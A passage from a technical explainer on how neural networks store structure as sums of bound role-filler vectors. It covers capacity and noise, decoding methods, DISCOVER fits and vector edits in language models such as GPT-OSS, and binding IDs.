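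The schemes are ranked by number of entries, and ranking them by memory used would give a different order. Each entry in the most compact scheme is an angle, which may take many bits to store, while each entry in Kanerva's scheme is one bit.

Most of the noise comes from adding vectors together, so storing bound pairs usually takes only slightly more entries than storing single items. MAP with plain sums needed 470 entries to store 15 single items and 490 to store 15 bound pairs. The increase was at most 11% for all the schemes except the two with sparse bits, where it was 22% and 44%.

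Another measure of capacity is the information recovered per entry. In the example with 4,096 entries, 100 pairs yield about 0.28 bits per entry and 200 pairs yield about 0.43, even though 18% of the readouts are then wrong. Frady and colleagues found that information per entry generally peaks at similar error rates. The peak was nearly 0.4 bits per entry for an alphabet of 27 symbols and over 0.5 for large alphabets. An earlier analysis by Plate, which assumed nearly perfect readout, gave a capacity of at least 0.16 bits per entry.

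### Typical and worst cases

The estimate of 100 pairs applies to a structure chosen without regard to the vectors. Some sets of items are much harder to store because their vectors happen to overlap in the same direction. Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, calculated the length needed to store s items from an alphabet of m, using plain sums of random vectors:

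- To decode one given set correctly with high probability, a length of order s ln m is enough.
- To decode every set of up to s items correctly, their guarantee requires a length of order s² ln m.

In a typical set of s items, the overlaps have mixed signs and partly cancel, so the crosstalk grows as the square root of s. In the worst set, the overlaps all have the same sign, and the crosstalk grows in proportion to s. The guarantee for every set requires the largest overlap between any two codebook vectors to be below 1/(2s). Among 2,996 random vectors with 4,096 entries each, the largest overlap is about 0.08, so the guarantee covers sets of at most six items.

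Thomas and colleagues also showed that outside noise and crosstalk reduce the same margin for error, so a vector that stores more items can tolerate less outside noise. These vectors can tolerate random noise about 12 times as large as noise designed to cause an error.

Comparing two whole structures can require much longer vectors than reading one item. Under the bounds of Clarkson and colleagues, checking whether an item belongs to a set of 100 requires a vector length on the order of 100 times a logarithm. Counting exactly how many items two such sets share requires a length on the order of 10,000 times a logarithm, because the noise depends on the product of the set sizes.

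### Noise in exact unbinding

A TPR with linearly independent roles has no crosstalk, but exact unbinding can amplify other noise. If the matrix S contains an error E, multiplying by the unbinding vector uⱼ gives:

(S + E) uⱼ = fⱼ + E uⱼ

If the entries of E are independent with standard deviation σ, the error in each entry of the recovered filler has standard deviation σ times the length of uⱼ. In the earlier two-role example, the unbinding vectors [1, −0.75] and [0, 1.25] both have length 1.25, so unbinding increases the noise's standard deviation by 25%.

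For two roles of length 1 with an inner product of c, the noise amplification factor is 1/√(1 − c²). It rises to 7 when c is 0.99 and 22 when c is 0.999. With more roles, the factor is 1 divided by the distance between a role and the closest weighted sum of the others. A role can therefore be hard to isolate even if it isn't close to any single other role. Random roles amplify noise by a factor of about 1.4 when they fill half of the dimensions and about 10 when they fill 99%.

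Self-addressing unbinding, which uses the role vector itself, doesn't amplify noise when the role has length 1, but it lets crosstalk through. Linear regression balances noise amplification against crosstalk. Frady and colleagues trained a regression readout on example sums and their known contents. The readout corrects for overlaps between the stored vectors, and noise in the examples keeps it from relying on directions that carry little signal.

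Regression greatly reduced crosstalk when the number of positions times the number of symbols was at most about D, the number of entries in the vector. Above that, it did no better than ordinary unbinding. The main example has two roles and 2,996 fillers, which make 5,992 combinations for 4,096 entries, so regression would help little.

### Decoding all the items together

Ordinary unbinding treats the other pairs as noise, but they are not truly random. Once a system has identified them, it can subtract them. Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations*, compared ten decoders, several of which use this idea:

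- Explaining away decodes every position, subtracts all the guesses except one, decodes that position again, and repeats until the answers stop changing. If most of the first guesses are wrong, the subtraction adds noise.
- Matching pursuit reduces this risk by subtracting the most confident guess first.
- LASSO, a form of regression that favours answers with few non-zero entries, looks for a small set of items that adds up to the whole vector.

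Combining the methods gave the best results. On vectors of 500 entries, the highest rate in earlier work was 1.20 bits per entry for a small codebook and 0.60 for a large one. Kleyko and colleagues raised these to 1.40 and 1.26. The combination needs more computation, because the decoder must decode the whole structure even if the user wants only one item.

LASSO comes from compressed sensing, which studies how to recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a small number of weighted sums. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each entry of an activation vector is such a sum, taken over m features of which k are active. The standard method, basis pursuit, finds the list of feature values that has the smallest sum of absolute values among those that reproduce the vector exactly. It can recover any set of k active features from a vector with on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions.

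Linear readout needs more dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that reading every set of k features with fixed inner products takes at least on the order of (k²/log k) × log(m/k) dimensions, and that k² log m is enough. Adding a threshold or a bias to each readout makes little difference. The k² factor reflects the worst case, as does Thomas and colleagues' bound for every set.

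For random sets, a one-step readout does nearly as well as basis pursuit. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) analyses a readout that adds a bias to each inner product and then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. With n features in d dimensions, this readout identifies the active features with high probability if at most on the order of d/log n are active, the same scaling as in the crosstalk calculation.

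The difference matters for interpretability because the next layer of a network can apply only a simple readout in one step, while a researcher can run an iterative decoder for as many steps as needed. The researcher may therefore recover features that the next layer cannot use.

### How trained networks differ from random codes

Training determines the vectors in a neural network, and they don't behave like independent random draws.

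Related items have similar vectors, which makes them harder to tell apart. Suppose the right item and a wrong one have a cosine similarity of ρ, where 0 means orthogonal and 1 means pointing the same way. The right item's lead over the wrong one falls to 1 − ρ. The noise in that lead also falls, because crosstalk affects similar items similarly, but only in proportion to the square root of 1 − ρ. Telling the two items apart therefore takes about 1/(1 − ρ) times as many dimensions, or ten times as many when ρ is 0.9. This is why *John* scored so close to *Mark* in Plate's test sentence.

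Similarity between vectors can also be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) examined how small networks compress features that tend to occur together. The networks gave these features overlapping directions, so interference between them often reinforced the correct signal. This made the whole set of features easier to rebuild, especially when the network had few dimensions. VSA designers sometimes use overlapping vectors on purpose. *Vector Symbolic Architectures as a Computing Framework for Nanoscale Hardware* (Kleyko, Davies and colleagues, 2021) notes that systems can use correlated vectors for similar numbers, or learn their vectors from data.

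Stored pairs can also differ in weight. The noise variance a pair adds is proportional to its squared weight, so a pair with ten times the weight of the others adds as much as 100 of them. If a vector of 4,096 entries holds two pairs and one has ten times the weight of the other, the correct item for the lighter pair scores 4.5 standard deviations above a wrong item, the same margin as when the vector holds 100 equal pairs.

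The third difference is that a few entries can be far larger than the rest. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) defines massive activations as values that are very large in absolute terms and rare among the values around them. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with a maximum of 30–40 in Llama-3-8B. One or two directions accounted for 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with such large values, compared with hundreds of directions in models without them.

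The crosstalk calculation assumes that all D entries contribute equally. If two vectors both have the value 8,000 in the same entry, and their other entries have magnitudes close to 1, their cosine similarity is almost exactly 1 even if all the other entries differ. Clean-up by cosine similarity is then useless until the researcher removes or rescales that entry.

Massive activations seem regular enough for this correction to be practical. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traced them to the normalisation and feed-forward weights of a single layer, after which the residual stream carries them to later layers. The affected token's properties hardly changed between inputs, so subtracting an average vector should remove much of the effect. The constant offset in a linearly transformed TPR could do the same. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*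 (2026) also found that they usually appear in early layers and then persist, so most layers of an affected model would need the correction.

Because of these differences, the formula for random codes can't show how many items a particular network stores. A researcher can use it as a reference point, but has to measure the accuracy of unbinding on the network's own vectors.

### Computing with superposed features

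A network also has to compute with the features it stores. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes a layer as computing in superposition if it computes more output features than it has neurons. In a standard test case, a layer receives many yes-or-no features and has to compute, for many pairs of them, whether both are present.

A layer can compute with fewer features than a vector can store. If few features are active at once, the number that a vector can store grows exponentially with its dimension d. But a layer of width d has only about d² weights to specify which pairs of inputs it combines, and there are more possible choices of pairs than a fixed number of weights of limited precision can encode. Micah Adler and Nir Shavit used a counting argument of this kind in 2024 to derive lower bounds on the size of networks that compute such combinations.

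They also designed networks that come close to the limit. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), these networks handle nearly d² features by applying a threshold after each stage. Like clean-up, the threshold turns a value near 0 or 1 into exactly 0 or 1, so small errors don't build up from one stage to the next. An earlier design by Kaarel Hänni and colleagues keeps approximate values and alternates between layers that compute and layers that reduce the error. It is guaranteed to work for circuits up to about d^1.5 features wide. For a width d of 4,096, the two results correspond to about 17 million and 260,000 features, ignoring logarithmic factors.

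The two results are not directly comparable. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the choice between exact and approximate readout doesn't fully explain the gap between published bounds. The width needed also depends on how the inputs are encoded, how many are active, and whether later layers can use the outputs.

Small networks can learn to compute in superposition, though the training objective affects whether they do. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) trained 50-neuron networks to apply ReLU to 100 inputs. When training minimised the squared error, the networks computed half of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest. When it minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more, they computed all 100 about equally well. The best alternative without shared neurons had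 a loss about 26 times as high.

However, *The Ball and the Box* (2026) shows that a layer can have an expected error rate below 10⁻²¹ per output and still fail on most inputs, because with enough outputs at least one is usually wrong. It also notes that trained networks may not use the mechanisms in the theoretical designs, and that several of those mechanisms are consistent with having far fewer dimensions than features.

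## Do trained networks store structure as sums of bound pairs?

Unbinding can read a network's activation vectors only if they are at least roughly sums of bound pairs. Training doesn't require this, because it adjusts a network only to produce the right outputs. One test is to replace the network's vectors with exact sums of bound pairs and count how often the output is still right. In most networks studied so far, accuracy barely falls. The evidence that each pair makes its own additive contribution is stronger than the evidence that a general rule binds fillers to roles.

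### How DISCOVER works

DISCOVER, short for "dissecting compositionality in vector representations", fits a linearly transformed TPR to the vectors of a trained network, known as the target. McCoy and colleagues illustrate it with a recurrent network that reverses lists of up to six letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. An encoder reads the letters and compresses them into a vector of 64 numbers, and a decoder writes the reversed list from that vector alone. The method has four steps:

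1. Choose the fillers and a role scheme, which is a rule that gives each filler its role. Here the fillers are the letters.
2. Run the target on many inputs and record its vectors.
3. Fit the formula W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ) + b to the recorded vectors. Training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to minimise the mean squared error. The target itself doesn't change.
4. Compute vectors for new inputs with the fitted formula and feed them to the target's decoder. The approximation accuracy is the share of inputs for which the decoder produces the entire correct output.

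The decoder plays no part in the fitting, so nothing pushes the formula towards vectors that the decoder happens to read well.

McCoy and colleagues compared five role schemes. For the list Q M Z C, they assign these roles:

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C | Roles in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third | fourth | 6 |
| Right-to-left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last | 6 |
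| Bidirectional | (0, 3) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | 21 |
| Wickelroles | edge and M | Q and Z | M and C | Z and edge | 729 |
| Bag-of-words | present | present | present | present | 1 |

In the bidirectional scheme, the numbers are the counts of letters before and after the filler. A Wickelrole consists of the filler's two neighbours. The bag-of-words scheme gives every letter the same role, which tests the hypothesis that the vector doesn't record order.

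In ten separately trained copies of the reversing network, bidirectional roles gave an approximation accuracy of at least 99.98%. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, while left-to-right and bag-of-words roles did poorly. Success is far from automatic, because a linearly transformed TPR can represent only a narrow class of functions. With left-to-right roles, for instance, the vectors v for different lists must satisfy

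v(Q M Z) − v(Q S) + v(V S) = v(V M Z)

because the terms for Q and S cancel. A recurrent network can compute a far wider range of functions, most of which break such equations.

### Recurrent networks and the effect of the task

In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018), McCoy, Linzen and colleagues introduced the method under a different name. They trained recurrent networks on lists of one to six digits, using tasks such as interleaving, which means taking digits alternately from the two ends of the list. The role scheme that fitted best depended on the task.

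| Task | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Bag-of-words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Reverse | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Interleave | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Sort | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Sorting is a useful control because the original order of the digits doesn't affect the answer. On this task, a scheme without positions works almost as well as any other, so these networks seem to store order mainly when the task needs it.

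No role scheme fitted a network that read and wrote its lists in both directions. That network was only 83% accurate at copying, so it may not have learned a consistent way to store order. McCoy and colleagues (2018) also examined four sentence encoders, networks that turn a sentence into one vector for tasks such as rating film reviews. Bag-of-words roles fitted them nearly as well as any structured scheme, so the researchers guessed that the encoders stored a bag of words plus some incomplete structure. In a separate test with matched sentences, the encoders showed some sensitivity to word order, which supported this guess.

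Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, applied the approach to SCAN, an artificial language of commands. A recurrent network learned to translate commands such as *jump opposite left* into the actions turn left, turn left, jump. No hand-made role scheme exceeded 44% accuracy, while roles that a separate network learned from the vectors reached about 95%. They also introduced constituent surgery, in which they subtracted the fitted vector for one filler-role pair from the network's real vector and added the vector for another pair. Replacing *opposite* with *around* in the vector made the network produce the actions for *jump around left*.

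The experiments of 2026 extend the method to other architectures. McCoy and colleagues trained four types of network to copy, reverse and interleave letters, with ten networks for each of the 12 combinations:

- a multilayer perceptron
- a recurrent network
- a standard transformer, whose decoder can consult a separate vector for each letter
- a "bottleneck" transformer, whose decoder can consult only one vector

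Bidirectional roles gave a mean accuracy above 0.99 in 11 of the 12 combinations and 0.973 in the other, the bottleneck transformer that reversed lists. Bag-of-words roles did poorly in every combination. Wickelroles always did worse than bidirectional roles, even though they gave the fitted model far more parameters. Part of that gap could be because Wickelroles don't distinguish some lists with repeated letters.

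The standard transformer provides the weakest of these tests. Each of its vectors probably needs to store only one letter, so a good fit is little evidence of how a network adds several pairs together. McCoy and colleagues designed the bottleneck version to force the transformer to combine pairs.

A bag-of-words scheme again fitted networks trained to sort letters reasonably well, though the best scheme for the standard transformer scored only 0.871. The transformer's vectors may follow a scheme that nobody tried, or they may be only roughly sums of pairs, and a low score alone can't distinguish these explanations.

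### Vectors at the end of a sentence

Language models have no separate encoder that compresses a sentence into one vector. McCoy and colleagues therefore studied the vector at the closing period in five layers of each of seven models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. The inputs were lists of three to five nouns, simple sentences such as *The spy helped the poet*, and more complex sentences with extra clauses, passives or adjectives.

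They first had to check that the period's vector contained the sentence. For each layer and type of input, they trained a small transformer to reconstruct the preceding words from this vector. The transformers reconstructed every simple sentence correctly. On most layers, they reproduced over 85% of the lists and over half of the complex sentences word for word. These transformers then served as the decoders for DISCOVER.

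The fitted vectors for simple sentences gave perfect accuracy when the roles were subject, verb and object. For lists, fitted vectors with bidirectional roles did about as well as the real ones. A scheme that used the preceding word as the role had 301 roles rather than 12 and did much worse, although it also contained enough information to reconstruct every list.

For complex sentences, bidirectional roles, which record only linear position, clearly outperformed roles based on grammatical position, a less expected result. They still did so when McCoy and colleagues trained new decoders to output a grammatical analysis of the sentence instead of its words. The period's vector therefore seems to store mainly word order, although other tokens' vectors may store more grammar.

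The formula can achieve high accuracy without reproducing the whole vector. Zhang and McCoy measured how much it reproduces with R², the share of the variation in the vectors that a fit accounts for. On their small recurrent networks, the fits averaged an R² of 0.94, with an accuracy of 99.97%. For three models designed to produce sentence vectors, R² was above 0.90, but for the period vectors of three language models they report only that it was above 0.60. The fit could therefore miss up to 40% of the variation in a language model's vectors. The missed variation may include both information irrelevant to the sentence's structure and structure that the chosen roles don't cover.

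The period experiments also can't show that a language model uses the stored pairs, because the decoder was a new network.

### Replacing GPT-OSS's own vectors

To test whether GPT-OSS-20b could use the fitted vectors, McCoy and colleagues gave them to the model and had it answer questions. The six tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting an English sentence: making it passive, putting it in the present tense and turning it into a question. The model was 76% accurate on syllogisms, 94% on passives and over 96% on each of the other four tasks.

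In all 25 layers, they replaced the vectors for every token that varied between questions and for the formatting tokens that followed. The instructions and worked examples kept their real vectors, and GPT-OSS computed its own vectors for the tokens of its answer. The test therefore concerns how GPT-OSS stores a question and does not show how it works out the answer.

McCoy and colleagues tested schemes in which each token's vector stored only that token and schemes in which it also stored every earlier token. They also varied whether the roles were general, such as linear position, or specific to the task, such as "adjective modifying the object". For every task, the best scheme included earlier tokens and used task-specific roles. Each role in this scheme specifies both the position of the stored word and the position of the token whose vector stores it. The word *tall* can therefore contribute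 differently to the vector for the noun it describes than to the vector for an unrelated noun.

With these roles, accuracy stayed close to GPT-OSS's own on every task. The largest drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

In five of the six tasks, the best scheme also had the most roles, so extra flexibility might account for some of its lead. But in the syllogism task, the best scheme had fewer roles than the second-best, 1,772 against 1,956. In the Python task, a simpler task-specific scheme with 99 roles slightly outperformed a scheme of linear positions with 1,329. On the three language tasks, linear positions did almost as well as grammatical roles, so these results alone are weak evidence that GPT-OSS stores grammatical roles.

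### Moving an adjective by editing vectors

If an activation vector is a sum of bound pairs, changing one pair should change only one part of the represented input. Constituent surgery tests this by making such edits. In the networks trained on letters, the edits almost always worked, and in the period vectors of language models, they succeeded nearly as often as the decoder read unedited vectors correctly.

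One edit in GPT-OSS starts from *The economists stopped the polite tourists* and moves *polite* from the object to the subject. In the vector for *tourists*, the fitted model represents *polite* as a filler whose role names both positions: object adjective, stored at the object noun. The edit removes this pair and adds *polite* with the role it would have if it described the economists:

new vector = old vector − W(*polite* ⊗ r₁) + W(*polite* ⊗ r₂)

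Here r₁ is the role "object adjective, stored at the object noun" and r₂ is "subject adjective, stored at the object noun". The offset b doesn't appear because it is the same before and after. The pairs for *economists* and *stopped* don't change. McCoy and colleagues made the corresponding changes in every layer and at every token whose vector should differ between the two sentences, using each layer's fitted values.

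If the task is to put the sentence in the present tense, GPT-OSS should now answer *The polite economists stop the tourists*. Edits that moved adjectives in this task succeeded 98% of the time. The researchers tried 31 kinds of edit across the six tasks, with 100 examples of each, and the average success rate was 90.3%. Some of the results were:

| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Change a number in an arithmetic problem | 0.978 |
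| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 0.978 |
| Change which Python function the program calls | 0.95 |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 0.950 |
| Move a prepositional phrase to the subject | 0.892 |
| Move a relative clause to the subject | 0.958 |

These edits affect many tokens. When the researchers edited only the vectors of the word in question, replacing a filler still worked almost as well, but changing a role worked much less often. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly at that word, and information about structure across the tokens that follow.

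Moving an adjective might only change its linear position, so McCoy and colleagues designed a test in which linear position and grammar disagree. In both of these sentences, *popular* moves from the fifth word to the eighth:

- *The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian* becomes *The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian*.
- *The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian* becomes *The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian*.

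The grammatical change differs in each case. If GPT-OSS stored only linear position, the edit computed for one sentence should also work on the other. In this pair, each edit always worked on its own sentence and never on the other. The results were less clear with relative clauses. In the worst case, edits computed for the wrong structure still succeeded 39% and 61% of the time, compared with 98% and 100% for the right ones. Grammatical roles therefore matter in GPT-OSS, but some of its structural information probably follows linear position too.

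### Does a good fit show binding?

A good fit can occur without any binding in the target. Suppose the fillers are *cats* = [1, 0] and *dogs* = [0, 1], and the roles are subject = [1, 0] and object = [0, 1]. The outer product of each pair has a single 1, in a different cell for every pair. Multiplying it by W then picks out one column of W:

- *cats* as subject gives column 1
- *cats* as object gives column 2
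- *dogs* as subject gives column 3
- *dogs* as object gives column 4

Training can set each column to any values, so the vector for *cats* as subject need not resemble the vector for *cats* as object. The formula is then a lookup table with a separate vector for each pair, which accounts for word order without a binding rule.

This solution exists whenever filler vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are fillers and role vectors have at least as many as there are roles. The fits to simple sentences used 100 dimensions for 96 words and 100 for three roles. The fits to lists used 300 dimensions for 300 nouns and 100 for 12 roles. Both sets of fits could therefore have been perfect even if the language models stored an unrelated vector for every pair.

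Such fits do show that the pairs' contributions add up. Zhang and McCoy checked this without fitting anything. In a sum, replacing one item with another changes the vector by the same amount, whatever the other items are. They used this to predict the vector of one list from the vectors of three others, and in the small recurrent networks the candidate closest to the prediction was the right list 99.2% of the time. The prediction would also work if each pair had its own unrelated vector, so this test can't detect binding either.

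To test whether a network binds by a general rule or gives each pair an unrelated vector, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula without certain pairs and then tested it on them. For the letter networks, the fitting examples never had A in first place, B in second, C in third, and so on, although the networks themselves had been trained on all these combinations. If the network binds by a general rule, the formula can predict the vector for A in first place from examples of A in other places and other letters in first place. If each pair has an unrelated vector, those examples provide no information about it.

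A decoder could still get some answers right by elimination. Take the list A M C D Q W, and suppose A, C and D are in positions where the formula has never seen them. A decoder that knew which letters were present could place M, Q and W correctly and then guess how to arrange the other three in the remaining places. There are 3! = 6 arrangements, so it would be right one time in six. With n held-out pairs, the best accuracy without binding is 1/n!:

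| Held-out pairs | Best accuracy without binding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 16.7% |
| 4 | 4.2% |
| 5 | 0.8% |

A single held-out pair proves nothing, and the test becomes more demanding of the no-binding account as n grows.

McCoy and colleagues checked the test on two networks whose encoders they had built. One encoder was a TPR, and the other gave each pair its own random vector. Ordinary DISCOVER worked well on both, which confirms that a good fit alone doesn't show binding. On held-out pairs, it still worked for the TPR but failed completely for the random vectors.

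The trained networks mostly behaved like the TPR. Among the letter networks, 11 of the 12 combinations of architecture and task scored well above the baseline when several pairs were new, though some of these varied between copies. The exception, the standard transformer that interleaved letters, had scored 100% on a different set of two held-out pairs, so its failure may depend on which pairs are missing. In the language models' period vectors, accuracy was also well above the baseline in most layers, but the first layer was sometimes at or below it.

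These results required an additional penalty during fitting that pushes entire dimensions of the filler and role vectors to zero, which leaves less room for a lookup table. McCoy and colleagues chose the penalty's strength on one set of held-out pairs and ran the final test on another. For fits to the middle layers of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, the penalty raised accuracy on examples with five held-out pairs from 0% to 86–90%. Ordinary fitting therefore seems to find a lookup table when it has enough dimensions, even if the target does bind.

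For GPT-OSS, the examples used to choose the penalty contained two held-out pairs, for which the baseline is 0.50:

| Task | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Syllogisms | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Python programs | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Passive sentences | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Present tense | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Questions | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The final tests gave the same overall result, with every task except arithmetic scoring well above the baseline. Arithmetic fell short even though edits to numbers had worked 97.8% of the time. Those edits used pairs already used to fit the formula, so they show that GPT-OSS stores the numbers as separate contributions, but not that it binds them to positions by a general rule. With so few digits, GPT-OSS could practically store a separate vector for each digit in each place. Alternatively, the fit may have had too few digits to learn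 the rule from, since three were missing from each place.

Even when the test succeeds, it doesn't show how the network represents combinations that were absent from its training data, and networks often handle such combinations badly. In a 2020 study by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, cited by McCoy and colleagues, networks trained on *hedgehog* only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. A network might learn systematic vectors for the combinations in its training data without learning a procedure that produces the right vector for a new one.

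### Approximate symbols

The fitted vectors sometimes worked better than the real ones. The decoder for complex sentences reconstructed 71% of the sentences from the real period vectors in GPT-OSS's middle layer and 96% from the fitted vectors, although it was trained only on real ones.

McCoy and colleagues take this as evidence for limitivism, which Smolensky proposed in 1988. It holds that neural networks are only approximately symbolic but approach symbol systems as they near some limit, such as unlimited training or zero noise. It lies between two older positions. Eliminativists think that neural networks make symbols unnecessary in theories of the mind, and implementationalists, such as Fodor and Pylyshyn, think that a network can match a symbol system only by implementing one. On the limitivist reading, GPT-OSS stores a noisy version of the bound pairs, the decoder learns to rely on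 them, and the fitted formula supplies a clean version.

The result is good evidence that the decoder relies on something close to bound pairs, but weaker evidence that GPT-OSS stores them imprecisely. The formula computes its vector from the true sentence, so it can supply details that the real vector has lost. The real vector probably also contains other information, such as which word might come next, and this could cause decoding errors even if every pair were stored exactly. Fitting removes whatever the pairs don't predict, so noisy pairs and exact pairs mixed with other information could both produce the jump from 71% to 96%.

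McCoy and colleagues also note that their edits succeeded 90.3% of the time, whereas a true symbol system would respond correctly every time. But the 9.7% of edits that failed reflect errors in the fit and in the choice of roles, as well as any imprecision in GPT-OSS. A researcher could separate these by checking whether failures become rarer as the fit improves.

### Chosen roles and fixed templates

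Choosing the roles requires expert knowledge. For the Python task, the researchers wrote a program that assigned roles such as "third token in the definition of the second function". They did this to separate the question of how a network stores structure from the harder question of which structure it stores. They also assumed the same roles in every layer, although different layers probably store different things. Because a richer set of roles can fit whatever a simpler set can, a good fit doesn't show which of the roles a layer uses.

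The inputs were also much simpler than ordinary text. Fixed grammars generated the sentences from short lists of words, and every word in the GPT-OSS experiments was a single token. The tests on held-out pairs used even more restricted sentences. In the passive task, for example, every sentence followed one template with six nouns in fixed places, so holding out a noun from one grammatical role also held it out from one position in the sentence.

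All of the tasks have exact rules that a short conventional program could follow, but much of language doesn't. The meaning of an idiom isn't the sum of its words' meanings, and a word's meaning often depends on the words around it. The fitted formula gives each filler one fixed vector per layer, so it can't represent these changes in meaning unless the roles account for them. It is still unknown whether bound pairs account for much of a language model's vector on ordinary text.

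### How a network might build such vectors

DISCOVER describes the finished vectors but doesn't explain how the network produces them. Standard networks don't compute outer products of fillers and roles. Soulos and colleagues suggest studying how the vector changes as the network reads each word of a command, and McCoy and colleagues leave the question to future work.

Attention could do the binding in a transformer. An attention head, one of several parallel units in an attention layer, multiplies the vectors it copies by a fixed matrix. If one head copied the subject's vector to the period and another copied the object's, the period's vector would be a sum of fillers, each multiplied by a matrix that depends on its role. Any such sum is a linearly transformed TPR. Each head copies only part of a vector, so several heads would probably have to work together.

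Some early evidence for this picture comes from GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. In *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024) interpreted the matrices that produce an attention head's queries, keys and values as unbinding, and its output matrix as binding. They found these matrices consist of nearly orthogonal vectors. Binding by matrix would need this property because multiplying by such a matrix roughly preserves the angles between input vectors, so different fillers remain distinguishable and the operation is easy to reverse.

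Knittel and colleagues also looked for bundling in the weights of MLP neurons. If a neuron detects any of several words, its input weights should resemble the sum of those words' vectors. For over 80% of neurons in the first layer, they found a sum with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the neuron's weights. In the middle layers, where the sums could also include the outputs of earlier heads and neurons, 30–50% of neurons reached 0.3.

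These scores are less impressive than they look. An approximation with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to a weight vector accounts for only a quarter of that vector's squared length, and one with a similarity of 0.3 accounts for 9%. There are also about 50,000 GPT-2 token vectors to choose from. Even if these were random, adding up the 40 closest to an arbitrary direction in the model's 768-dimensional space would give a vector with a cosine similarity of about 0.6 to that direction.

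The content of the sums is more convincing. One neuron's sum was mostly first names, such as *Chris*, *Kevin* and *Rebecca*, which chance would not produce. Another neuron seemed to promote the word *to* after words such as *relation*. When Knittel and colleagues set its output to zero, GPT-2's score for *to* fell after *In relation* but not after *I was listening*. This supports the idea that layers pass information by adding and reading nearly orthogonal vectors. It doesn't show that any head binds a word to a grammatical role, and the researchers describe their findings as preliminary.

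## What other ways of encoding structure could unbinding miss?

Sums of bound role-filler pairs describe many activation vectors well, but a network can also keep a role and its filler in the vectors of different tokens, or store several items along one direction with different magnitudes. An unbinding probe, which unbinds a chosen role from one activation vector and looks up the nearest filler, can fail in both cases.

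### Matrices, tensors and references

Wattenberg and Viégas sort most proposals for combining vectors into three classes: binding by matrices, binding by tensors, and references across tokens.

Matrix binding gives each position its own fixed matrix, so the ordered pair (x, y) becomes Ax + By. If A and B are random orthogonal matrices, a feature v has two nearly orthogonal versions, Av and Bv, and an inner product with Av shows whether v is in the first position. The same rule can encode trees if a parent's vector is M₁c₁ + M₂c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are its children's vectors. Applying the rule at each level gives every node its own product of matrices.

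Tensor binding covers the outer product and the compressed schemes derived from it. Wattenberg and Viégas think it maps less naturally onto current networks than matrix binding, which resembles what attention layers do. They cite a study that looked for tensor binding in CLIP, a model that links images and text, and found largely negative results. The difference between tensor and matrix binding matters little for unbinding, because both produce linearly transformed TPRs, with the whole structure in one vector.

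With references across tokens, a relation depends on how two vectors compare:

- **Distance:** In BERT, a language model from 2018, the squared distance between two words' vectors, after a fixed linear transformation, is close to the number of steps between the words in the sentence's grammatical tree.
- **Pointer:** One token's vector contains the position of another token. A readout from that vector gives the position but not the word there.
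- **Identifier:** Two tokens carry matching tags. A readout from one of them gives its tag but not its partner.

### Binding IDs

Identifiers have the most direct experimental support. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave language models passages that placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then asked which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model adds a tag, which they call a binding ID, to the vectors of each name and its country:

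- vector at the name = f(name) + b(k)
- vector at the country = g(country) + c(k)

Here k numbers the pairs. The tag vectors b(k) and c(k) can differ, but they share the index k. To answer the question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag has the same index as Bob's.

Most of the experiments used LLaMA-30B. In one, the researchers replaced only the activations at a country with those from another passage. The model then answered as if the original passage had mentioned the new country. In another, they altered the position information that attention uses, gradually moving the two names past each other. The answers barely changed, so the way the model matches names to countries doesn't depend on where the tokens are.

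The main test exchanged the tags directly. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the second tag and the first by averaging over 500 samples. They added this difference to one country's activations and subtracted it from the other's, then did the same for the names. The table gives accuracy according to the original passage:

| Change | Question about first person | Question about second person |
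|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the names' tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 0.97 or higher. The last row is the strongest evidence, because two edits that only damaged the vectors would not cancel each other out.

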